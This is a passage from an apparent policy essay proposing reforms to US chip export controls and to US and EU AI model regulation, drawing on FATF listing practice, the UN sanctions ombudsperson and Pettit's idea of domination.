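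Publishing the evidence against each listed country could expose informants and show smugglers which routes the authorities have found. BIS could instead publish a summary and give the details confidentially to each country's government. That would also partly address Singapore's complaint about the Megaspeed investigation.

BIS could borrow from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, in deciding when to remove a country from its own list. Kingsbury and colleagues report that even non-members could comment before the task force listed them. The task force also publishes what each country on its "grey list" still has to fix. BIS could similarly promise to remove a country that licensed its chip exports, admitted inspectors and could account for, say, 95% of its chips. Some governments might meet the criteria only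 on paper. The United States would also find it harder to use the list as leverage in talks about tariffs or digital taxes, a limit Brazil would want.

BIS could end the preference for American companies by offering the same exception to any company that reported monthly, accepted inspections and agreed to answer to American courts. A Malaysian cloud company could then compete on equal terms. The change would be simple to write into the rules, but BIS would have to check many more companies in places where it has little power, and American cloud companies would probably lobby to keep their advantage.

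Requiring a licence for every listed chip also looks disproportionate when the control on serving Chinese customers starts only at about 760 H100s. An exemption for small orders would help hospitals and universities in the five countries. Smugglers could split their orders to qualify, and some of the Chinese purchases that C4ADS traced were small enough to suggest that they would.

Independent review has a precedent, even for decisions based on secret intelligence. Kingsbury and colleagues complained in 2005 that the UN Security Council had no independent body to examine its sanctions. In 2009 the Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from its al-Qaida list. The United States could appoint a similar reviewer, with access to secret files, for countries on the chip list. The reviews would take officials some time, and some would go against them.

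Emergency orders such as the one in June need a different remedy. An order could lapse after 14 days unless the government gave its reasons to foreign safety institutes and heard their evidence. The June order lasted 18 days, so the government would have had to explain itself once. This would be easy with good evidence, but a government with weak evidence would have to admit that or let the model return. An expiry date could also put pressure on officials to restore a model before anyone had fixed it.

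The EU could invite foreign regulators to report dangers that European tests would miss, such as scams in languages that few Europeans speak, and require developers to test for them. It could also share fuller safety reports with regulators that promised to keep them confidential. The AI Office is already short of staff, so it would have to hire more people or do less for Europeans. Developers might object that sharing sensitive reports more widely would make leaks more likely.

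All these changes would still leave the final decision to Washington or Brussels. To reduce domination in Pettit's sense, the United States would have to limit its own discretion, for instance by guaranteeing ten years of chip supply to any country that met published conditions. If AI became much more dangerous in the third year, American officials would have to break the guarantee or keep supplying the chips. An emergency exception would make the guarantee safer for the United States, but buyers would have less protection if American officials alone decided what counted as an emergency.

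The rule-making states could also let others help choose the level of risk. The American and EU governments could agree to restrict a model whenever a panel of safety institutes, including some from Kenya, Brazil and Singapore, found that it exceeded a jointly chosen limit. They could do this under their own laws, without a treaty. They would sometimes have to withdraw a model they wanted to keep, or leave one available that they considered too dangerous. Anything less is unlikely to satisfy governments that object mainly to having no part in the decision.
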